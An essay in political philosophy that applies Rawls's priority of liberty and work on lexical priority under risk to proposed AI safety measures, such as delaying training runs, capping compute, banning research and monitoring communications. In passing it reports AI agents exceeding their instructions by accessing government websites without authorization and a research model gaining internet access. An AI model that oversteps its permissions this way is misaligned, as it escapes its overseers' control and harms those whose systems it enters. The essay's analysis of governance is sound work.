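Suppose a law would cut everyone's income by a third and reduce the chance of total catastrophe by one in a billion. If any chance of saving liberty outweighs any amount of wealth, society must pass the law, and then the next one like it. Alternatively, liberty could take precedence only when its loss is certain. Society could then reject the law, but it could also ignore a one-in-two danger of catastrophe if it stood to gain enough money, and the priority of liberty would almost never apply. The other possibility is to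 give liberty precedence only when the danger exceeds some cut-off.

Huemer shows how demanding it would be to refuse to tolerate any risk, using the example of a donor who thinks one artistic masterpiece is worth more than any improvement in the lives of people who are just getting by. Almost anyone has some minute chance of producing a masterpiece if paid to try, so the donor should spend everything on art, however many poor people the money could have helped. A government that ranked liberty above all other goods in the same way would have to spend everything on minute chances of protecting it.

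Giving liberty infinite value would be no better. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith describes a doctor choosing between three medicines for a fatal disease. All of them work, but their chances of killing the patient range from 20 per cent down to almost nothing. If death is infinitely bad, any chance of death is infinitely bad too, so the doctor has no reason to choose the safest medicine. In the same way, a government that gave liberty infinite value would have no reason to prefer a small risk of catastrophe to a large one.

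We can avoid that result by scoring each outcome with two numbers, one for liberty and one for wealth, and using wealth only to break ties, which is what Rawls's lexical order amounts to. The doctor can now choose the safest medicine. But we would still have to choose the law that costs a third of everyone's income, because it slightly improves the score for liberty. Almost every policy makes a catastrophe slightly more or less likely, so ties would be very rare and wealth would hardly ever matter. Rawls notes in the lecture that someone with preferences of this kind has no utility function. We therefore can't add wealth to the formula for expected liberty without giving up strict priority.

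### Probability thresholds

A cut-off for acceptable risk fits Rawls's later theory fairly well. He could say that a scheme of liberties is adequately secure once the chance of losing it falls below some level, such as one in a thousand (again an invented figure), and that society may then pursue wealth and opportunity.

Critics call any such figure arbitrary and ask why it shouldn't be two in a thousand. This isn't a serious problem for a legislature, which has to make similarly arbitrary choices when it sets a voting age or a speed limit.

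A more serious problem is that small risks accumulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an example from Frank Jackson and Michael Smith in which two skiers are each about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can stop each skier only by shooting. You believe that you may shoot a murderer but must never kill someone who doesn't know about the danger, and you accept up to a 10 per cent chance that the person you shoot is innocent. If the chance is 8 per cent for each skier, you may shoot either of them. But there is a 15 per cent chance that at least one is innocent, so you apparently may not shoot both. Judging each shot separately would avoid this, but with the odd result that you could kill them with two bullets but not with one.

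Suppose the law forbids any single bill from creating more than a 1 in 1,000 risk of total catastrophe. A parliament could still license ten laboratories in ten separate bills if each laboratory had a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing one. Together the laboratories would create a risk of about 1 in 200, which is five times the limit and would rule out licensing them all in a single bill.

For criminal trials, Huemer rejects the natural reply of limiting the total risk. A country that holds millions of trials is almost certain to punish an innocent person, however careful it is, so it would have to close its courts to stay within the limit. A limit might also mean that a jury had to demand stronger evidence because other juries had already taken risks.

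The reply works better for total catastrophe because such a catastrophe can happen only once, while a country can survive many wrongful convictions. It is reasonable for laboratories to share one allowance, which means a new laboratory may have to wait until an old one closes.

We still have to decide what period the allowance covers and whose risks count towards it. An allowance of one in a thousand each year permits a risk of about 9.5 per cent over a century. If twenty countries each keep within an allowance of one in a thousand, the total risk is about 2 per cent. But if each country has to count the risks that the others create, one reckless country could use up the allowance for everybody, and no laboratory anywhere else could open.

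Another proposal, from Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch, is to limit the risk to each person rather than the total risk. This would keep the courts open, since any one citizen is very unlikely to be imprisoned for someone else's crime. But Huemer points out that it can favour much worse actions. Suppose a soldier could end a war either by shooting one person who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian, or by letting a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroying it with a nuclear missile. If the limit for each person is 10 per cent, the soldier must destroy the city. Such a limit is especially unsuitable for total catastrophe, because it treats a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone as more acceptable than an 11 per cent chance of killing one person.

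Chad Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2018) defends strict priorities differently, by arguing that we may leave very small risks out of a decision. We can then drive to a pharmacy to buy a friend painkillers, even though we think a life matters more than any number of headaches and know that we might kill someone on the way.

Martin Smith agrees that some risks are small enough to ignore but thinks the idea is unstable if probability alone decides which ones. Suppose we may ignore any outcome less likely than 1 in 5 million, and you take a painkiller for your friend from a pile of ten million pills, one of which is poisoned. You may then ignore the risk of poison. But you were just as unlikely to pick any other particular pill, so if we count each pill as a separate outcome, we may ignore every outcome and have none left to consider. Smith's solution is to ignore outcomes that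 would be sufficiently abnormal, whatever their probability. Picking the poisoned pill is unlikely but not abnormal, since you had to pick some pill.

This idea is promising for familiar dangers. A government following it would take laboratory leaks seriously, because they happen in the normal course of events, and ignore disasters that would require a string of freakish accidents. The idea is less useful for new technologies, where people disagree about what is normal. If a powerful AI system turned against its developers, some experts would be astonished and others would say such behavior was to be expected.

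The simplest solution is to give liberty a very large but finite weight. Huemer proposes that if a violation that is sure to happen counts as W against an action, a violation with probability p should count as p × W. A one-in-a-billion chance of a violation then counts for almost nothing. But enough wealth could in principle justify even a guaranteed loss of liberty, which Rawls would not accept.

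It may be possible to avoid that problem by limiting how much wealth can ever count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes theories that do this for other goods. Suppose losing all liberty counts as −1,000 and prosperity can never count for more than 1. No amount of prosperity could then justify the certain loss of all liberty, but great prosperity might justify a risk of up to one in a thousand. This also resolves the puzzle of the ten laboratories, because their combined risk counts for about 5 and nothing they produce could be worth that much. Critics object that such theories require extreme caution once people are close to the upper limit. A very rich society would refuse almost any gamble to become richer, which seems sensible when everyone's liberty is at stake.

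### Nozick's objection to minimizing losses

The formula for expected liberty leaves out who loses what. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, criticized theories of this sort as a "utilitarianism of rights". They protect rights instead of welfare, but they still let us wrong one person to reduce the total number of wrongs. Nozick thought rights are side constraints, limits on what we may do to people whatever our goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* gives the standard example: you may not kill an innocent person even if that is the only way to stop a murderer from killing three others.

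Rawls lets the state limit a liberty to protect other liberties, which a strict side constraint would forbid, but he denies that it may take liberty from some people just to give others more. He and Nozick reject utilitarianism for much the same reason. It can be rational for me to accept a loss now to avoid a greater loss to myself later, but it doesn't follow that I should bear a loss so that somebody else can avoid one.

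Total catastrophe is an unusual case because everyone would lose everything. The biologist whose article the government bans would die in the pandemic too, so the ban might be worth accepting for the biologist's own sake. With the invented figures of 10 per cent for p0, 4 per cent for p1 and 1 per cent for q, the restriction increases a person's expected liberty as long as it takes away less than about 5.3 per cent of that person's liberty.

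Now suppose that the ban takes no liberty from most citizens but takes 30 per cent from one person in a thousand, the biologists whose scientific careers it ends. The average loss is only 0.03 per cent, so the ban easily passes the original test. But each biologist's expected liberty falls from 0.900 to 0.665. Rawls's test for unequal liberty was meant to detect this kind of loss, which is hidden in the average. A government should therefore do the calculation for the people who lose most, and if they would be worse off, it should find a measure that restricts them less.

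For Nozick, rights protect people's choices as well as their interests, so the state could not justify restricting biologists just by showing that every one of them would be better off. But he also thought that we may expose others to some kinds of harm only if we compensate them, and that we need their consent when compensation is impossible. Nobody could compensate the victims of a total catastrophe. A state that stops a developer from running an uncontrollable AI system may therefore be enforcing a side constraint, because the developer has no right to risk everyone else's lives. This argument doesn't apply to a journalist who merely criticizes the safety laws.

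Nozick also left open whether side constraints still hold when breaking one would avert a "catastrophic moral horror". If they don't, he would have to say, as Rawls would, how likely the horror must be before someone may break a constraint.

### How long emergency powers last

In the worked example, the decision depends on whether q is above or below 4.2 per cent, so it would be useful to know how often emergency powers become permanent. In the familiar cases, some ended and others lasted. The Sedition Act of 1798, which made it a crime to defame the American government, lapsed in 1801, and Rawls notes that it had caused so much resentment that nobody revived the offence. Britain held its postponed election in 1945. But the United States still has the Espionage Act of 1917, and Hitler's government never restored the freedoms it suspended after the Reichstag fire.

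We can't estimate how often emergency restrictions last or lead to dictatorship from a few famous cases. We remember the laws that caused outrage and the emergencies that ended in dictatorship, and probably forget most of the restrictions that expired or stayed in force with little notice. We would need a list of emergency restrictions that didn't depend on how well known they became.

Even a reliable rate would not give us q. The Espionage Act has lasted for more than a century, which is evidence about c because it shows that a restriction may reduce liberty for much longer than anyone intended. But the United States still holds elections, so the Act's survival is not evidence of permanent tyranny. Nazi tyranny ended after twelve years because other countries defeated it. No tyranny has yet proved permanent, which suggests that q is usually low. This evidence would be much less reassuring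 about a worldwide government with advanced surveillance, since there would be no other country to defeat it.

A temporary dictatorship can also change the result. Suppose that, in addition to the original dangers, the restriction has a 10 per cent chance of producing a dictatorship that eventually falls. If the dictatorship removes 30 per cent of people's liberty over the whole period, the restriction is still better, but only by 0.903 to 0.900. If it removes 40 per cent, the restriction is worse, so a government can't defend its plan just by showing that any dictatorship would end.

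The cases suggest that a restriction is easier to end when it has a time limit and people can still oppose it. The Sedition Act had an expiry date, and Britain's Parliament had to renew its own term every year. In both countries, people could still vote against those responsible. The Reichstag decree took away the freedoms that Germans would have needed to oppose it. A restriction that leaves critics free to speak is less likely to become permanent, which is another reason to give political speech the special protection Rawls gives it.

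Wartime powers may be a misleading guide to measures against catastrophe. Everyone can see when a war is over, and people then expect their liberties back. The danger from a laboratory method has no such end, so restrictions on publishing it may last longer than wartime ones.

An expiry date would help, but it could let the protection lapse while the danger remained. Suppose the expiry date raises p1 from 4 to 5 per cent and lowers q from 5 to 1 per cent. Expected liberty rises from 0.892 to 0.921, which is enough for a restriction that had failed to pass. If the lapse raised p1 to 8 per cent instead, expected liberty would be 0.892, the same as without an expiry date.

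## Which AI safety measures would pass the test

The worked example used invented probabilities, but a government that wants to restrict something because of AI has to estimate the actual probability of a catastrophe, and experts disagree widely about it. Their disagreement matters less for several of the leading proposals, because these would not restrict any basic liberty.

### How well established the danger is

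In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) cite several estimates to support a draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. They are not neutral, but the estimates they cite vary widely.

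The broadest estimate comes from a 2023 survey of researchers from top AI conferences. Of those who answered, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if someone developed AI that could outperform humans at all tasks. The median answer was therefore below 10 per cent.

Some prominent people are more worried. Yoshua Bengio, the most cited living scientist, put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent in 2023. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization at 10 to 25 per cent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction.

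None of these figures can simply replace p0 in the formula for expected liberty. The survey's question assumed that someone had already built the AI, and an "extremely bad" outcome need not end every liberty. The respondents also answered three years ago, when models were far weaker. p0 is the chance of catastrophe without a particular restriction, whereas a forecaster who expects governments to act will already have included the effect of that action in the estimate.

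In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks that good choices could make the risks of AI very small, and he rejects the idea that AI is a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, knowing the overall risk is less useful to a legislature than knowing how much a given law would reduce it, and the surveys don't measure that.

Other evidence comes from observed events at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In August 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A model is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers did not intend. In September the company paused training of its most advanced models, Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. It had just disclosed that AI agents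 had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorization.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, reports that a research model had gained limited access to the internet and that the pause lasted from September 20 to October 1. OpenAI now trains its most capable models without a live internet connection and can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

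Anyone can now see that developers sometimes fail to contain their own models. Rawls wanted a government to rely on ordinary observations like this. But these failures don't show that a more capable model would kill or subjugate everyone, and experts still dispute the arguments that one would.

Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable, since societies take strict precautions against far smaller risks, for example in the nuclear industry. That is a good argument for safety rules. But nuclear safety rules mostly restrict what companies do with dangerous equipment, so the comparison supports similar rules for AI much better than it supports censorship.

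### Blocking or delaying a training run

Amodei wants legislation to cover risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and the pace of the most advanced development. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, says that under such legislation, government agencies or licensed third parties would test the most capable models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. If a model failed, the government could stop a company from releasing it, or even from continuing to train it internally, without having to show that harm was imminent. Parekh says this comes close to requiring a licence to train.

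The speed limit targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which in turn help build even better ones. The proposed law would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a new model before using it to improve the next, according to Parekh's companion article, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment.

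Rawls's rule gives little reason to object to any of this. He does not count owning or running means of production as a basic liberty, and the data centres that train models are means of production. A government may therefore restrict training for reasons that would never justify restricting speech, including ordinary economic policy. It needn't prove that a total catastrophe is likely or that no milder measure would work.

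A company might object that it trains models to learn something, so a ban on training is a ban on inquiry. Even if we accepted this, a 90-day wait would be closer to a regulation than a restriction, because it affects when the company may use its model, not what anyone may think or say. An indefinite block would be harder to describe as a regulation, but the company's researchers would still be free to argue that the agency was wrong.

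A government could also use the power to block training to censor speech. If a minister stopped a training run because the company's last model gave unflattering answers about the government, that would restrict speech, whatever the official reason. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions, and a Rawlsian should insist on one, since the rule of law is among the basic liberties. The agency should have to give its reasons, and the company should be able to challenge them in court.

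Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes milder measures. It would require developers to publish test results and regular risk reports and to hire an independent evaluator. California and New York already require some of this. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and proposes requiring companies to document the safety of a training run before continuing it. The proposal concerns reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for doing well. OpenAI's pause in September shows that a developer can stop without being ordered to.

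But voluntary pauses last only as long as the company wants them to. Amodei says six weeks is a very substantial delay when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a reason to expect few of them to wait long alone. Parekh notes that when Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on superintelligence, they proposed no role for government and no means of enforcement.

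The waiting period ends by itself, and a block could end once the company had safeguards to match the model's abilities. Either measure could still be unwise, even though the priority rule doesn't cover it. If a delay held up new medicines, Rawls's second principle would require a legislature to consider how that affected the least advantaged.

### Capping and registering computer chips

The idea of an international limit on AI computing power goes back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). The draft by Scher and colleagues is far more detailed. It would ban any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need none.

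To enforce this, governments would register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would have to keep them in declared facilities, where they would be monitored. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations but two years to perform 10^24, so nobody could easily carry out a forbidden run on an unregistered cluster.

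The limit would heavily burden the industry, but it wouldn't restrict a basic liberty. Rawls thinks a just society might own its means of production publicly, so it could surely register them. The treaty would leave large data centres in private hands, and a business that had to move a smaller cluster into a declared facility could still use it remotely. People could also keep using existing AI models.

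This verdict depends on the threshold staying high. Rawls protects personal property, which surely includes a home computer. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. To give the same protection, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year, about two after two years, and less than one after three. Inspectors might eventually have to check computers in people's homes, which the treaty's drafters agree would be morally undesirable. Avoiding this is one of their main reasons for restricting research as well.

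Amodei now prefers limits based on what a model can do. These would be milder, since they would allow a large but harmless model, and they would reward companies for making models safer. Scher and colleagues would also prefer them in principle, but say nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. The priority rule doesn't require a government to choose the milder option here.

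Some of the treaty's other provisions do raise questions of liberty. Inspectors could examine training data that contains health or banking records, although the draft limits what they may copy or disclose. Rawls does not list privacy as a basic liberty, but Nickel would. As a last resort, countries could sabotage or bomb a data centre to stop someone from building superintelligence. A strike might kill people, so it would need a much stronger justification than registering chips.

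The treaty also puts the United States and China in charge of an Executive Council that can amend it without the consent of other members. Citizens of other member countries could vote out the government that joined, but they would have no vote over the US or Chinese government. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters first. The treaty has no expiry date, though it is reviewed every three years. For Rawls, a permanent limit on owning chips is no more troubling than one on owning explosives, but permanent control by two governments is a problem for equal political liberty.

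### Banning the publication of research

The treaty would also restrict research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Governments would have to ban the most dangerous kinds of this research, and could not fund, teach or publish it themselves. Research into particular uses of AI, such as drug discovery, could continue.

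People disagree about whether scientific inquiry is a basic liberty in its own right. But a ban on publishing plainly restricts freedom of speech and doesn't just regulate it.

A ban on publishing ways to train AI models with less computation is harder to defend than a ban on publishing a method for making a pathogen. Someone who reads the pathogen method can use it to make a weapon. A method that halves the computation needed for training is useful for every kind of model, including harmless ones, and it leads to catastrophe only if somebody uses it to build a system that nobody can control.

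Scher and colleagues worry about the total effect of many such papers. As with the ten laboratories that each carried a small risk, no single paper may matter much, but together they could make the limits on computation useless. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation required by a factor of about seven. These are good reasons to think limits on chips would not be enough forever. But they also mean that a ban would have to cover most of a field of research, and a government should need more evidence for a broader restriction.

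The ban on research that would undermine verification is even harder to justify. Suppose a computer scientist discovers that a company could evade the inspectors by dividing a training run among hundreds of small clusters. Publishing the method might help someone evade them, but like Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb, it would also be the best evidence that the government's policy doesn't work. A law could let the scientist publish the conclusion and show the details only to independent experts, but then the public would have to trust the experts.

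Other methods might achieve a good deal without a ban. In 1975, biologists at the Asilomar conference voluntarily agreed to guidelines that ruled out certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. After the Cold War, the International Science and Technology Center supported peaceful work for Soviet weapons scientists so that they would not sell their skills. The treaty would also let scientists continue "controlled" research under supervision. A government would have to explain why measures like these were not enough.

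The ban would burden relatively few people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and that about 70,000 people attend the leading conferences. Some of them would lose the work they had trained for. Rawls counts free choice of occupation as part of the liberty of the person, so a government should check whether those who lose most would still be better off with the ban than without it. They could move to permitted research, so they would lose less than if they had to leave science.

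The official in charge of the treaty's technical body could also immediately widen the definition of restricted research for up to 30 days if waiting would pose a security risk. Rawls holds that the law must be public and that nobody should be punished for an act that was not an offence when they did it. Scientists would therefore need clear notice of any change, particularly since the drafters suggest countries might consider making the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence a crime against humanity.

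The ban would probably not end soon, either. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions once researchers had years of success in solving alignment problems and largely agreed on which methods work, which they accept might take decades. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created, and the government used arms regulations to restrict cryptography until 1996.

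A ban on a specific, demonstrably dangerous method could satisfy Rawls's rule. The treaty's ban is much wider, and the present evidence about AI is probably too uncertain to support it.

### Monitoring private communications

To find forbidden research, the draft treaty relies on interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, auditors inside some organizations, and protection for whistleblowers. It does not call for governments to read everyone's messages, but it lets each country use its own intelligence methods, which can include intercepting signals. A government that feared a secret project might search private messages for signs of one.

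Such a search would affect several basic liberties. People who know that officials read their messages may stop criticizing the government, avoid unpopular groups, or keep religious doubts to themselves. Monitoring therefore seems to restrict speech rather than just regulate it, even though everyone may still say what they like. Rules of debate regulate speech in a way that makes it easier for people to be heard, whereas monitoring makes some of them afraid to speak. Letting officials search people without any reason to suspect them would also weaken the rule of law.

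A general search would be hard to justify as necessary because it could flag far more innocent people than guilty ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 million people know enough about AI to be worth monitoring, that ten of them are working on a secret project, and that the monitoring system wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag about 10,000 innocent people to find at most ten guilty ones. If the government monitored only the 5,000 researchers at the top companies, it would flag about five innocent people, though it might miss a project somewhere else.

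A judge could instead issue a warrant for the messages of particular people when there is evidence against them. Governments can also look for the chips, which are harder to hide than a conversation. AI companies already check for users who ask their models for help with biological weapons, and this is much less intrusive than reading what those users write to their friends. As long as these methods work reasonably well, general monitoring fails Rawls's test.

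Monitoring private messages would be difficult to end because citizens may never learn that it is happening. The case for it would be stronger if a few people with ordinary computers could build a superintelligence, since chip inspections and warrants might not find them in time. Even then, a society would have to consider the risk that the monitoring itself would lead to permanent subjugation.

### Suspending elections or political advocacy

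Neither Amodei's plan nor the draft treaty includes anything like the parliament's proposal to postpone an election for ten years. But a government that had halted AI development might also fear that voters would reverse its decision.

Rawls would let a government suspend elections or political speech only in a constitutional crisis. A possible future disaster from AI is not such a crisis in a country with a working legislature, which can fund inspections, require a larger majority to repeal safety laws, or try to persuade the public.

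Recent experience also gives little reason to think elections are the obstacle. Parekh reports that candidates for governor who had campaigned on tougher rules for data centres won in states including Texas, Ohio and Georgia in the American elections of November 2026. Senate Democrats are now preparing a comprehensive AI bill. Some voters may have cared more about local effects than about extinction, but they did not punish candidates for wanting to restrict the industry.

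In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and scientific consensus that it was safe. A government that had cancelled elections would have no reliable way to know whether the public supported the ban or wanted it lifted.

Limits on advocacy might be less explicit. The draft treaty forbids its members to "encourage" prohibited research. This is presumably aimed at governments that fund such research or recruit people to do it, but an official could also accuse a newspaper of encouraging the research if it argued for ending the ban. Any law that put the treaty into effect should explicitly allow people to argue against the treaty, praise the research it forbids, and campaign for their country to withdraw.

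### The verdicts compared

In the table, "allowed" means that a view has no objection based on liberty. The measure might still be bad policy.

| Measure | Saving the whole system of liberties | Protecting bodily integrity | Security as a separate right | Danger alone is not enough | Less liberty for some |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking or delaying a training run | Allowed: training models is not a basic liberty | Allowed: the law may forbid reckless exposure to death | Allowed, perhaps required: states must protect people from serious threats | Allowed: people can still criticize the decision | Allowed if voters and courts can control the agency |
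| Capping and registering chips | Allowed: large clusters are means of production | Allowed, but bombing a data centre needs its own justification | Allowed: chips matter less than safety from serious threats | Allowed if searches follow the law | Doubtful: two governments would set rules for everyone |
| Banning the publication of research | Only a narrow ban, if nothing milder would prevent catastrophe | Only for methods that create a serious danger to life | Allowed if really necessary, since Shue does not treat all speech as basic | Technical details only, on good evidence | Doubtful: researchers must gain enough safety to make up for their loss |
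| Monitoring private communications | Not allowed in general: it could itself lead to subjugation | Not allowed in general: warrants are milder | Not allowed in general: arbitrary searches make people less secure | Not allowed in general: it discourages criticism | Not allowed if the people watched cannot control the watchers |
| Suspending elections or advocacy | Not allowed while free institutions can protect themselves | Not allowed: it destroys the core of political liberty | Shue refuses to suspend elections; Mittiga might allow it in an emergency | Not allowed outside a constitutional crisis | Not allowed: rulers keep power that everyone else loses |

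The views agree more about the mildest and harshest measures than about restrictions on research, mainly because they differ over how much protection technical speech deserves and how much evidence a government needs before restricting it.

### The charge that controls threaten liberty more than AI does

Some critics think governments would abuse the powers they need to control AI, and that this abuse is a greater danger than AI itself. Scher and colleagues consider this objection to their own treaty and concede that an authoritarian government could misuse centralized chips, records of training runs and lists of researchers.

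Supporters of a halt reply that the present course is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world, with little to stop them from making their rule permanent. This is the most extreme form of the problem of sole control. Halting development would give societies time to set up institutions that could govern such a system. In the meantime, narrow legal powers, transparency and shared control between countries could limit abuse.

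That is a strong reply to anyone who would leave the companies alone, but it is less convincing to someone who prefers a milder law, such as one that let an agency block dangerous training runs while leaving research free. The treaty has to be better than that law, not just better than an uncontrolled race. Scher and colleagues also point out that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research. These precedents make the treaty more feasible, but they shouldn't reassure people who think those powers already go too far.

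Amodei makes a different appeal to liberty, arguing against stopping AI development altogether. He calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. Scher and colleagues agree that a pause by the United States alone would achieve little, because they think a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. They conclude that the halt must include China and, eventually, every country.

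A worldwide halt would answer Amodei's worry about losing the race, if governments could verify it. But it would give the Chinese government a veto over the treaty's rules, including any proposal to relax them. The American government would have the same veto, so neither could permanently tighten the rules without the other's agreement. These vetoes would protect people in each country from the other's government better than from their own, because an American or Chinese official could still use the treaty as an excuse to harass a critic at home.

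Rules that come from the industry also raise the suspicion that they would favor its largest companies. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes Amodei as asking the government to impose his own proposals on every leading AI company, and says they have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. If only the largest companies could afford to comply, the law might leave a few of them in control of the technology. This risk is a reason to keep the testing agency independent of the companies and to apply the strictest rules only to the most dangerous models, but it does not show that the rules violate anyone's basic liberties.

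The critics' concern for liberty can also support acting early. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought controlling training was enough, because it was not obvious that existing models could contribute much to superintelligence. They warned that more capable models would require controls on their use, which would be more invasive. Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models now write most of the code at major AI companies. If models can do much of the work of building their successors, inspectors may soon have to examine what people ask models to do, and many of those requests are private. A waiting period before a new model is allowed to help build the next one would address part of this danger by restricting a few companies, without anyone having to read the public's requests.
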